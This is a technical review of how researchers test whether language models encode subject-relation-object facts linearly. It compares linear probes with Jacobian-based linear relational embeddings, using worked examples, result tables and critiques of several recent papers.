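# Methods for finding linearly encoded relations in language model representations

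## Relations, hidden states and the meanings of "linearly encoded"

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model ranks "trumpet" first, so its weights must store the fact in some form, and some part of its computation must retrieve it. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, ask whether a very simple operation could replace that part. They take the vector the model has computed once it has processed "Davis", multiply it by a fixed matrix, add a fixed vector, and check whether the result points to "trumpet". If this operation captures the relation and not just this one fact, it should also map the vector for Carol Jantsch, a tuba player, to "tuba".

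There are two families of methods for finding such a matrix. One fits a linear probe, a small linear classifier or regression, to the model's internal vectors. The other differentiates the model, measuring how the output changes when the internal vector changes slightly, and builds the matrix from those measurements. Both have found relations that look linear, but they rest on different evidence, and "linearly encoded" covers at least three claims that may not all be true of the same relation.

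The facts are standardly written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The relation is the type of link between subject and object, and many pairs share it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) assembled 47 relations in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, with triples such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), (banana, has color, yellow) and (doctor, has gender, man). As the last example shows, a triple records an association the model has learned, which need not be a fact.

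### From "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet"

Suppose the prompt splits into four tokens: "Miles", "Davis", "plays", "the". A transformer, the standard design for language models, looks up a vector for each token and passes the four vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own. For position i and layer ℓ, with a for the attention update and m for the MLP update,

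x_i(ℓ) = x_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position, here "the", by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one vector per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

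Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Davis" is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in". If later steps get the answer from that state, it must contain many facts about Davis at once.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the route that information usually takes to the final position by blocking that position's attention to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches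 the final position before information about the subject.

The subject's hidden state can be read with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "football" and "throws". Over the layers, the share of the top 50 tokens at the last subject position that came from Wikipedia passages about the subject rose to nearly half. This build-up is called subject enrichment. In GPT-2, most of it came from the early MLPs. Zeroing their updates cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

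In the next step, extraction, at least one attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts. Geva and colleagues found that in the subject's hidden state, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000, so the attention heads raised its rank substantially when they extracted it.

That rank also shows the limits of the logit lens. *U-Space* (2026) describes the lens as implicitly approximating the remaining layers as the identity, as if they did nothing. The Jacobian lens, a later readout, replaces the identity with an averaged matrix of derivatives. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

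Later work complicates the route without overturning it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and found that in those built on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the last subject token. This hardly matters for a linear readout, because it concerns how the subject's hidden state is formed, not what can be read from it. Two other findings matter more. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies attention heads that read the relation tokens and mostly ignore the subject. Given "plays the", such a head would favour instruments in general, whoever the player is. The pattern looks weaker in larger models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that when the answer depends on a year stated in the prompt, the year acts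 partly through the last subject token and partly by a direct route to the final position, so some of the answer never passes through the subject's hidden state.

### Affine maps and the Jacobian

The subject representation s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject after a chosen layer. The object state o is the late-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The model's computation between them is a function o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt.

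A linear map multiplies s by a matrix W. An affine map also adds a constant vector b, giving Ws + b, and most work on "linear" relations allows this constant. The constant can account for effects that don't depend on the subject, such as the contribution of an attention head that favours instruments for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues tested the hypothesis that, for a given relation, one W and one b approximate F for all subjects.

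The architecture does not guarantee linearity between s and o. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure", since layers read from it and write to it through matrices. But the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that the stream is only additive. Adding a vector v at one layer does not simply shift later hidden states by v, because every later MLP and normalisation step responds non-linearly to the change. Only the step from the last hidden state to the token scores is linear by construction. The objection seems right, so linearity between s and o has to be measured.

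The Jacobian is one way to measure it. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of F: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j changes. Near a chosen point s₀, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates F by

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + b, where b = F(s₀) − Js₀.

So a derivative at a single point already yields an affine map.

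Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Let hidden states have two coordinates instead of several thousand, and let F(s₁, s₂) = (s₁s₂, s₁ + s₂²). Treat the first output as the score for "trumpet" and the second as the score for "guitar". At s₀ = (1, 2) the output is (2, 5), so the answer is "guitar". The general Jacobian has rows (s₂, s₁) and (1, 2s₂), which at s₀ are (2, 1) and (1, 4). Then Js₀ = (4, 9) and b = (2, 5) − (4, 9) = (−2, −4). Now apply this one map to four other subjects:

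| Subject representation | True output | Affine estimate | True answer | Estimated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 2.1) | (2.31, 5.51) | (2.30, 5.50) | guitar | guitar |
| (3, 3) | (9, 12) | (7, 11) | guitar | guitar |
| (5, 2) | (10, 9) | (10, 9) | trumpet | trumpet |
| (6, 3) | (18, 15) | (13, 14) | trumpet | guitar |

The estimate is nearly exact close to s₀. At (3, 3) the scores are wrong but the top token is right, and the softmax probability of "guitar" is 98% instead of 95%. At (6, 3) the top token is the wrong instrument. The estimate is exact at (5, 2), even though that point is further from s₀ than (3, 3), because this F is affine in s₁ when s₂ is held at 2.

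In a real model nobody can write F down, but automatic differentiation, which researchers already use to train networks, can compute J. The linear relational embedding (LRE) of Hernandez and colleagues averages J and b over a few subjects of one relation.

### From designed to discovered linear maps

The name "linear relational embedding" is older than the method used on language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) started from bare symbols and learned a vector for every concept and a matrix for every relation, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix would give a vector near the object's. Their simplest illustration is arithmetic modulo 10. The digits 0 to 9 can be placed on a circle, 36 degrees apart, with "+3" as a rotation through 108 degrees. This rotation takes the vector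 for 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. Their algorithm found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible triples and then completed all 90 correctly.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained the system to maximise the probability that the product was a noisy copy of the right concept and not of some other one, because minimising the distance between the product and the right answer makes all the vectors shrink to zero. On two small family trees with 112 triples, three-dimensional vectors were enough to complete 12 triples held out of training. The system found both aunts of a boy named Colin, though neither aunt triple was in the training data. On a larger tree of 49 real people, most errors occurred because the matrix for "brother of" behaved like "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton later applied the scheme to trees and lists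 in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001).

All of this work assumed linearity, and training shaped the vectors and matrices together so that the multiplication would work. Next-token training has no such objective, and a transformer has no designated matrix for "plays the instrument". If such a matrix nevertheless exists, the model has learned something like Paccanaro and Hinton's scheme without being explicitly trained to. Hernandez and colleagues found that this happens for some relations but not others.

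Linear encoding is a little odd, since models with different internal representations can produce identical predictions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model that produces a given next-token distribution or in none. That would tie these properties to what a model predicts rather than to the accidents of one training run. However, the theorem concerns the representation that feeds directly into the unembedding, so it gives no guarantee about the middle layers, where most searches for relations take place.

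The linear representation hypothesis is the broader idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is very hard to refute. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for example, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Linear probes on its hidden states distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy.

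### Three claims

For a given relation, "linearly encoded" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Some linear or affine map recovers the object from the subject representation.
- (b) The computation that the model applies to the subject representation is itself close to linear.
- (c) The model uses the direction that the method found, so that a change along it changes the answer.

Linear probes test claim (a). *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) defines this claim precisely. For a given set of possible answers, it compares the model's probabilities when the prompt contains both subject and relation with the probabilities that a linear map and a softmax compute from the subject alone. The strict version requires the two distributions to be equal; a weaker one requires only the same top answer. Neither version constrains how the model gets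 from s to o. In the worked example, a probe could easily learn the rule "trumpet if s₁ is above 4, otherwise guitar", which is right for all four subjects in the table, although F is curved and its derivative at (1, 2) leads to a mistake.

Derivative methods test claim (b), because they compute their matrix from F instead of fitting it to the answers. The usual check is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. A map that passes also establishes (a) for those subjects, since it is a linear map that recovers the object. But (a) does not establish (b), because a simple boundary can separate answers that the model computes in a complicated way, as the Othello-style rule for s₁ would suggest. Faithfulness is a lenient test of (b), as the row for (3, 3) shows. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls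 a Jacobian an "optimal local linear approximation", which means it is only guaranteed to be close to the model near the point where it is taken.

To discuss claim (c), we add a third coordinate, s₃, to the example. Suppose s₃ is large for jazz musicians, most jazz musicians in the data play the trumpet, and F does not depend on s₃. A probe may well predict "trumpet" from s₃, even though changing s₃ would not change the answer. The derivative with respect to s₃ is zero, so a Jacobian gives that coordinate no weight. In this respect, derivatives carry causal information that probes lack. But they describe the effects of very small changes near particular points, and turning "trumpet" into "guitar" may take a large change. The direct test is to edit the hidden state along the direction in question, run the rest of the model, and look at the answer.

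In practice, such tests show that one claim can hold without another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models of balanced brackets and found that probes could read off how deeply each bracket was nested. Removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour, so (a) held without (c). Directions computed from derivatives can also identify a category without giving reliable control over it. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used averaged Jacobians to find directions for categories such as "mammal". In Qwen3 14B, these directions identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but edits along them made the intended new category more probable than the old one in only 12% of cases.

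## Evidence from linear probes trained on activations

The most direct way to test claim (a), that some linear map recovers the object from the subject representation, is to fit one. Researchers collect the hidden states of many subjects, fit a matrix that maps them to known answers, and test it on subjects they left out. This takes little compute because the language model only has to process each subject once. A good score on new subjects supports the claim, but how strongly depends on the details of the experiment, and some published evidence is weaker than it appears from the scores.

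### Building a relation probe

To probe for a relation such as "plays the instrument", researchers usually take the model's activations at the last token of the person's name. They don't know in advance which layer will work best, so in many studies they fit a separate probe at every layer.

A probe's target can be the true label from a database or the model's own answer. These differ whenever the model is wrong. If a model answers "trombone" for the tuba player Carol Jantsch, a probe for "tuba" tests whether the hidden state contains the correct answer, while a probe for "trombone" tests whether it contains what the model will output. The model's own answer is the relevant target for claims about the model's computation. Some studies avoid the choice by keeping only subjects for which the model answers correctly.

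After choosing a loss and fitting the probe, the researcher tests it on held-out data. The researcher has to split the data by subject, so that no subject appears in both the training and test sets. Two prompts that begin with the same name produce the same vector at the name's last token, so a probe could otherwise pass by memorising that vector. A stricter split holds out whole groups of subjects. Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They fitted their maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

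In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) applied this method to people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. They used a probe to predict the unembedding vector of the object's first token, and ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the prediction. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right token always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) averaged 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. On a separate set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, the right token came first 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common object. The best layers were roughly 50–80% of the way through the network.

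For people, the score was already 0.44 at the input embeddings, where the hidden state at "Davis" is only the stored vector for that token and contains no information about "Miles". A probe can still use what a surname suggests about nationality, and which answers are common. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore a better measure of what the model's layers contribute than 0.69 alone.

### Four ways to fit the map

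Logistic regression gives each possible answer y a weight vector w_y and a constant b_y. It scores the answer as w_y·s + b_y, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax, and minimises the average of −log(probability of the target). A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, so only subjects near the boundary affect its position. The SVM does not use probabilities.

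Difference of class means needs no optimisation. The researcher subtracts the average hidden state of the guitarists from that of the trumpeters and uses the result as a direction. This method is hard to overfit, but it ignores how subjects vary around the averages. Suppose there are trumpeters at (1, 4) and (1, −2), and guitarists at (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). The means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the method scores each subject by s₁ + s₂, with the boundary at zero. The trumpeters get 5 and −1 and the guitarists get 1 and −5, so one of each is misclassified. Logistic regression and an SVM would both separate the classes perfectly, since the sign of s₁ is enough to distinguish them.

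The difference also appears in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues found that class averages identified the right parent category for 40% of test entities and an SVM for 55%. The SVM had an advantage because they added some of the test data to its training set, since it cannot predict a label it has never seen. Their own directions, computed from averaged Jacobians, reached 75% and beat both alternatives in all 20 combinations of four models and five domains. A linear readout can therefore do better than a trained probe, so a poor probe score does not refute claim (a).

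Least-squares regression predicts a vector, the object state o, by choosing W and b to minimise the sum of ‖Ws + b − o‖² over the training subjects. The result has the same form as an LRE, but it comes from fitting pairs of subject and object states instead of differentiating the model. If each state has 4,096 coordinates, W has nearly 17 million entries. With fewer training subjects than coordinates, infinitely many matrices will usually fit the pairs exactly, so researchers penalise large entries (ridge regression) or limit the matrix's rank.

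Ravfogel and colleagues limited the rank to 512 and replaced squared error with cosine similarity, which ignores length, because squared error made the predicted vectors shrink. They probably shrank because the best guess under squared error is the average of the plausible targets, and an average of many different directions is short. Ravfogel and colleagues call their target more demanding than o because the probe has to reach the output vocabulary without the model's last step. But their target is easier in another respect, because all trumpeters share one target vector while each has a different o, which makes the task closer to classification than to reproducing the model's state.

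### Matching the model's probabilities

The strict version of relational linear probing, as Valer and colleagues define it, requires a probe to match all of the model's probabilities. Let s_i be the hidden state at the end of context i, which may be a name or a whole sentence, and let Y be a set of k possible answers. Let p_i(y) be the model's probability of answer y when the prompt contains both the context and the question, rescaled so that the probabilities in Y sum to 1. The relation can be linearly probed if one set of weights and constants satisfies, for every context,

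p_i(y) = q_i(y), where q_i(y) = exp(w_y·s_i + b_y) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′·s_i + b_y′).

Marconato and colleagues proved that this follows from a stronger property. Suppose that the final hidden state for context plus question is an affine function As_i + a of the state for the context alone. The model scores answer y by taking the dot product with the answer's unembedding vector g_y:

(As_i + a)·g_y = s_i·(Aᵀg_y) + a·g_y.

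The weights w_y = Aᵀg_y and constants b_y = a·g_y satisfy the definition. The converse does not hold, because probabilities over three answers depend only on the differences between their scores. A perfect probe for past, present and future therefore constrains the final hidden state along at most two directions out of thousands.

The KL-based relational probe (KL-RP) of Valer and colleagues looks for such weights by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

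KL(p_i ‖ q_i) = Σ_y p_i(y) log p_i(y) − Σ_y p_i(y) log q_i(y).

The first sum does not depend on the probe. Substituting the formula for q_i into the second leaves the loss for one context,

log Σ_y′ exp(w_y′·s_i + b_y′) − Σ_y p_i(y)(w_y·s_i + b_y),

which training averages over all contexts. Its gradient with respect to w_y is (q_i(y) − p_i(y))s_i, so the weights stop moving once the probe's errors no longer correlate with the hidden states. The loss is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. If the model puts all its probability on one answer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the model's answers. (The formula printed in the paper has the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would make the divergence negative.)

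Suppose the model gives "past", "present" and "future" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a probe gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The probe's top answer matches the model's, but the divergence is 0.36, which the loss penalizes. On Llama-3.1-8B, an SVM trained on the model's top answers matched them almost as well as KL-RP did for verb tense, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.94 and 0.95. But the SVM's divergence was 0.76, compared with 0.02 for KL-RP, and was worse than the 0.57 of a probe trained on scrambled data.

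### Language, tense, subjectivity and truth

Valer and colleagues ran KL-RP on four sets of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were to identify a sentence's language (out of 20), its tense (past, present or future), whether it expresses a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They trained on 80% of the sentences and tested on the rest. These are properties of whole sentences, so the results are only indirect evidence about relations like "plays the instrument". The truth task is the most relevant, because judging "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" requires recalling a fact.

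Matching the model is trivial if the model always gives the same answer. To detect this, they compute a collapse score,

C = 1 − H(p̄) + mean of H(p_i),

where p̄ is the model's average answer distribution and H is entropy, a measure of spread that runs here from 0 (all probability on one answer) to 1 (equal probabilities). If the model says "yes" with certainty every time, both entropies are 0 and C = 1. If it always splits evenly between "yes" and "no", both are 1 and again C = 1. If it is certain of "yes" for half the sentences and of "no" for the other half, H(p̄) = 1, each H(p_i) = 0, and C = 0.

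The collapse score also determines how well a probe could do while ignoring the sentence. The best such probe would always output p̄, and its average divergence would be (1 − C) ln k. The last column of the table gives this divergence, calculated from the reported collapse scores. The other columns give results for the middle layer of each model.

| Question | Model | Collapse score | F1 against the model's answers | KL divergence | Divergence of best constant guess |
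|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Llama | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.62 |
| Language | Gemma | 0.22 | 0.62 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
| Tense | Llama | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Tense | Gemma | 0.05 | above 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| Subjectivity | Llama | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Truth | Llama | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

For Llama, the probe's divergence is more than 90% lower than a constant guess's on language, tense and truth, which is strong evidence for the strict form of claim (a) on these questions. Gemma's results are more mixed than its F1 scores suggest. On truth, the probe usually picks the model's top answer, but its probabilities are only about a fifth better than a constant guess. Gemma's answers tend to be extreme, so each confident disagreement between probe and model adds a lot to the divergence.

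The table leaves out Gemma on subjectivity, where the collapse score was 0.91. A constant guess there has a divergence of about 0.06, so a low divergence would be uninformative, and the probe's F1 was only 0.50. Llama's subjectivity answers matched the human labels with an F1 of 0.63, slightly below the score from always choosing the more common label. The probe still predicted those answers with an F1 of 0.88, so a linear map can evidently recover a model's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

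Different answers become readable at different depths. In Llama, F1 for language and tense was high from the early layers, whereas F1 for subjectivity and truth peaked in the middle layers. Gemma showed a similar pattern, except for subjectivity. The divergence often increased again in the last layers, more in Gemma than in Llama. This is a minor problem for the theory, because Marconato and colleagues' results apply directly to the last layer. A plausible explanation is that the last layers prepare the sentence's next token, and the sentence's tense or truth may no longer matter for that.

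Wording made a modest difference. Asking the question about language in Italian or Spanish instead of English lowered Gemma's F1 by about 12.5 points on average across layers, while Llama's fell only for Italian, by 6.7 points. For truth, Valer and colleagues tried the answer pairs True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No. Llama's scores hardly changed at any layer, while Gemma's varied noticeably in the early layers and converged to 0.90–0.92 by the middle layers. But each wording has its own probe, so the probes could reach similar scores using different directions.

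### Reading the relation instead of the object

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the relation between two named entities, such as "child", "part of" or "constellation". Each prompt contains a sentence with two blanks, and the model has to write out the sentence with the names filled in. The probes use the model's activations from just before it writes the second name.

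Probes trained on the separate outputs of individual attention heads reached 90–91% accuracy in four Llama and Qwen models, with five relations and five training examples of each. Probes on the summed attention output reached 75–87%, so adding the heads together seems to make the relation harder to decode. When the input was limited to what the heads had copied from the last token of the subject, accuracy fell to about 65%. This fits the route described in the previous section, where information about the relation reaches the final position mainly from other words.

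With 16 relations, F1 scores averaged 67–72%, but scores for individual relations in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Probes tended to be less precise for relations with many possible objects. Examples of "constellation" resemble each other, so the probes could be detecting telltale words. Popovič and Färber checked which words drove each prediction and found that only 5–8% of errors were strongly associated with such vocabulary. Because the sentence in the prompt usually states the relation in some form, these results show that the model represents the relation roughly linearly, but not whether a linear map can get the object from the subject.

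### What a high score can hide

A probe is itself trained, so it could learn the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this, using ELMo, an older language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task assigns each word type a random label, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. The model can't encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

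A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but had far more capacity to memorise, which is a good argument for linear probes. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but was less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because probes on the first layer had easier access to the word's identity.

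The control task is less useful for factual relations, though. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance correct guesses on the rest. If every test subject is new, that share is zero, so a probe for instruments would score near chance on the control task whatever it had learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also points out that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the control may not resemble the real task much.

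When a probe is tested on new subjects, the bigger danger is that it detects a correlated attribute instead of the relation. In the previous section's example, a probe predicts "trumpet" from a coordinate for jazz musicians. A permuted baseline doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures what a probe can achieve from the frequencies of the answers, and a probe that detects jazz would easily beat it. Valer and colleagues built such a baseline by training KL-RP on hidden states randomly reassigned to other sentences' answers, and got F1 scores on Llama of 0.05 for language and 0.36 for tense.

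Sakata and colleagues ran an even narrower shuffle test. They fitted their maps on correct labels and shuffled the parent labels only at test time, and accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. Any accurate predictor would fail on shuffled test labels, but the result does rule out the possibility they were worried about, that the maps only distinguish lower levels of a hierarchy from higher ones.

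A better control would shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different kind of probe, which predicts whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help when patched into another run. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for instruments would be to shuffle them among jazz musicians only and refit the probe. A probe that had only learned "jazz" would do equally well on the shuffled labels.

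### Wide random features

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, even when its score is properly measured on held-out data. When an input that depends on some hidden factors passes through a wide network with random weights, each unit computes a different curved function of those factors. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them it can approximate almost any smooth function of the factors, including the factors themselves.

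They demonstrated this with two factors, 256 random cosine functions and a small neural network. With about 100 random units, a linear probe on the untrained network already recovered the factors almost perfectly, as it did on a trained one. They propose three diagnostics to separate the two cases:

- Reverse predictivity. Regress the features on the factors, and measure what share of the features' variance the factors explain. In the simulation with 1,024 units, it was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without the penalty. It levelled off near 0.2 for random networks.
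- Spectral concentration. Find the directions along which the features vary most, as many as there are independent factors, and check whether they are linear functions of the factors.
- Transfer. Train the probe under one condition and test it under another, such as the same scenes in a different drawing style.

A probe on the image model DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.33–0.66 for a randomly initialised copy, depending on how the probe was tuned. Reverse predictivity was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the random copy. Moving the probe to another drawing style reduced the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random copy. So training had added structure that survived the change of style, but positions accounted for a small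 part of what the model represented.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models, and the objection seems to apply to some features of language more than others. The language or tense of a sentence depends fairly regularly on its words, so a wide random network might well make it linearly readable. But a random function of the letters in "Miles Davis" can't reveal that he played the trumpet, except insofar as names hint at such facts. Ravfogel and colleagues have direct evidence in a toy setting. They trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, then fitted linear readouts and tested them on held-out subjects. When the subject vectors were trainable, the readouts were nearly perfect in all models with enough capacity. When the vectors stayed at their random starting values, readouts from them were at chance, even though large enough models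 still memorised every fact.

The objection still has some force, because a trained model's early layers may store a fact in a curved form that becomes linearly readable because the hidden state is so wide. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration don't help much, since a hidden state holds many facts about a person, and the person's instrument will explain little of the variance even if the model encodes that fact perfectly linearly. Transfer is more informative, and the split by continent in Sakata and colleagues' study is one such test.

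### A definition that random vectors satisfy

Width has a more basic consequence when there is no held-out test. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) call a relation linearly encoded if there are two matrices L and R such that La + Rb = 0 exactly when the words with vectors a and b are related. To measure how nearly this holds, they minimise the average of ‖La + Rb‖² over related pairs, while requiring ‖La + Rb‖² to be at least 1 for every unrelated pair. Without that requirement, setting both matrices to zero would always minimise the average.

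One study tested 40 relations between words, starting from 100 related pairs for each, in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and in the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. For inflection (such as singular and plural) and derivation (forming one word from another), the error was exactly 0 in all three. It averaged 0.45–0.47 for encyclopedic relations such as country and language, and 0.81–0.92 for lexical relations such as part and whole. The study concludes that models encode morphology almost perfectly linearly, and that relations in which one word has many partners are harder to encode linearly.

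Both halves of the result follow largely from the definition. Suppose that (a, b), (a, b′) and (a′, b) are all related. Then

La′ + Rb′ = (La′ + Rb) + (La + Rb′) − (La + Rb) = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0,

so the definition forces (a′, b′) to be related too. India is related to Hindi and English, and Britain to English, so Britain would have to be related to Hindi. Bananas can be yellow or green and grass is green, so grass would have to be yellow if the list doesn't already say so. No choice of vectors can avoid this. The definition can hold exactly only if the words fall into separate blocks, with everything on one side of a block related to everything on the other. A positive error for country and language is therefore unavoidable, and says little about how the model encodes them.

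One-to-one relations have the opposite problem, because a probe can fit even arbitrary pairs with zero error. Take p pairs (a₁, b₁), …, (a_p, b_p), where the a vectors are linearly independent and so are the b vectors. A matrix can map linearly independent vectors to any vectors, so we can choose perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_p and set La_i = u_i and Rb_i = −u_i. Every related pair then gives La_i + Rb_i = 0, and every unrelated pair gives u_i − u_j, whose squared length is 2, which meets the requirement. This construction doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works equally well if the vectors are random or if "dog" is paired with "tables" and "table" with "dogs".

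Random vectors are almost always linearly independent if there are no more of them than coordinates. GloVe's vectors have 300 coordinates, the neural models' have more, and the derivational relations have between 101 and 202 pairs. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues restrict which matrices their method can find, but it can still use, without penalty, spare dimensions in which all related pairs give zero. They also gave random vectors to words missing from GloVe, which would not have raised the error.

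The argument can therefore account for all of their zero error on morphology. Encyclopedic relations have 104–284 pairs, still fewer than 300, so the contrast with them comes from the block rule rather than from size alone. Morphology may well be linear in these models, but this experiment would have given the same result if it were not. Fitting L and R on 80 of the pairs and testing them on the other 20 would fix this. Random vectors would fail that test, so a low error on the new pairs would be evidence that morphology is linear.

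## Evidence from the model's own derivative for one relation

A trained probe can recover the right answer using a method the model never uses, so testing claim (b), that the model's own computation is close to linear, requires a map derived from that computation. The best-known attempt to derive one is the linear relational embedding (LRE) of Hernandez and colleagues.

### From eight prompts to one map

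For "plays the instrument", the procedure is:

1. Pick eight musicians whose instruments the model names correctly.
2. Write a prompt for each of them. It lists the other seven musicians with their instruments and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
3. Run the model on each prompt. Record the subject representation s_i, at the last token of "Miles Davis" after layer ℓ, and the object state o_i, which here is the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt.
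4. Compute the Jacobian J_i of o_i with respect to s_i, holding the rest of the prompt fixed, and the constant b_i = o_i − J_i s_i.
5. Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight constants to get b.
6. For a new musician with subject representation s, compute LRE(s) = βWs + b, where β is the slope factor, and turn the result into token scores with the model's final normalisation and unembedding.

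"Miles Davis plays the" has several sensible continuations, and the seven solved examples make an instrument the most likely. No step involves training. Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples because that was the most that would fit on one graphics card. For most relations, the scores began to level off after five examples.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) later found that LREs fitted to examples the model got wrong worked about as well as those fitted to examples it got right. This makes sense because a model that wrongly says a tuba player plays the trombone is presumably still running the computation that retrieves instruments.

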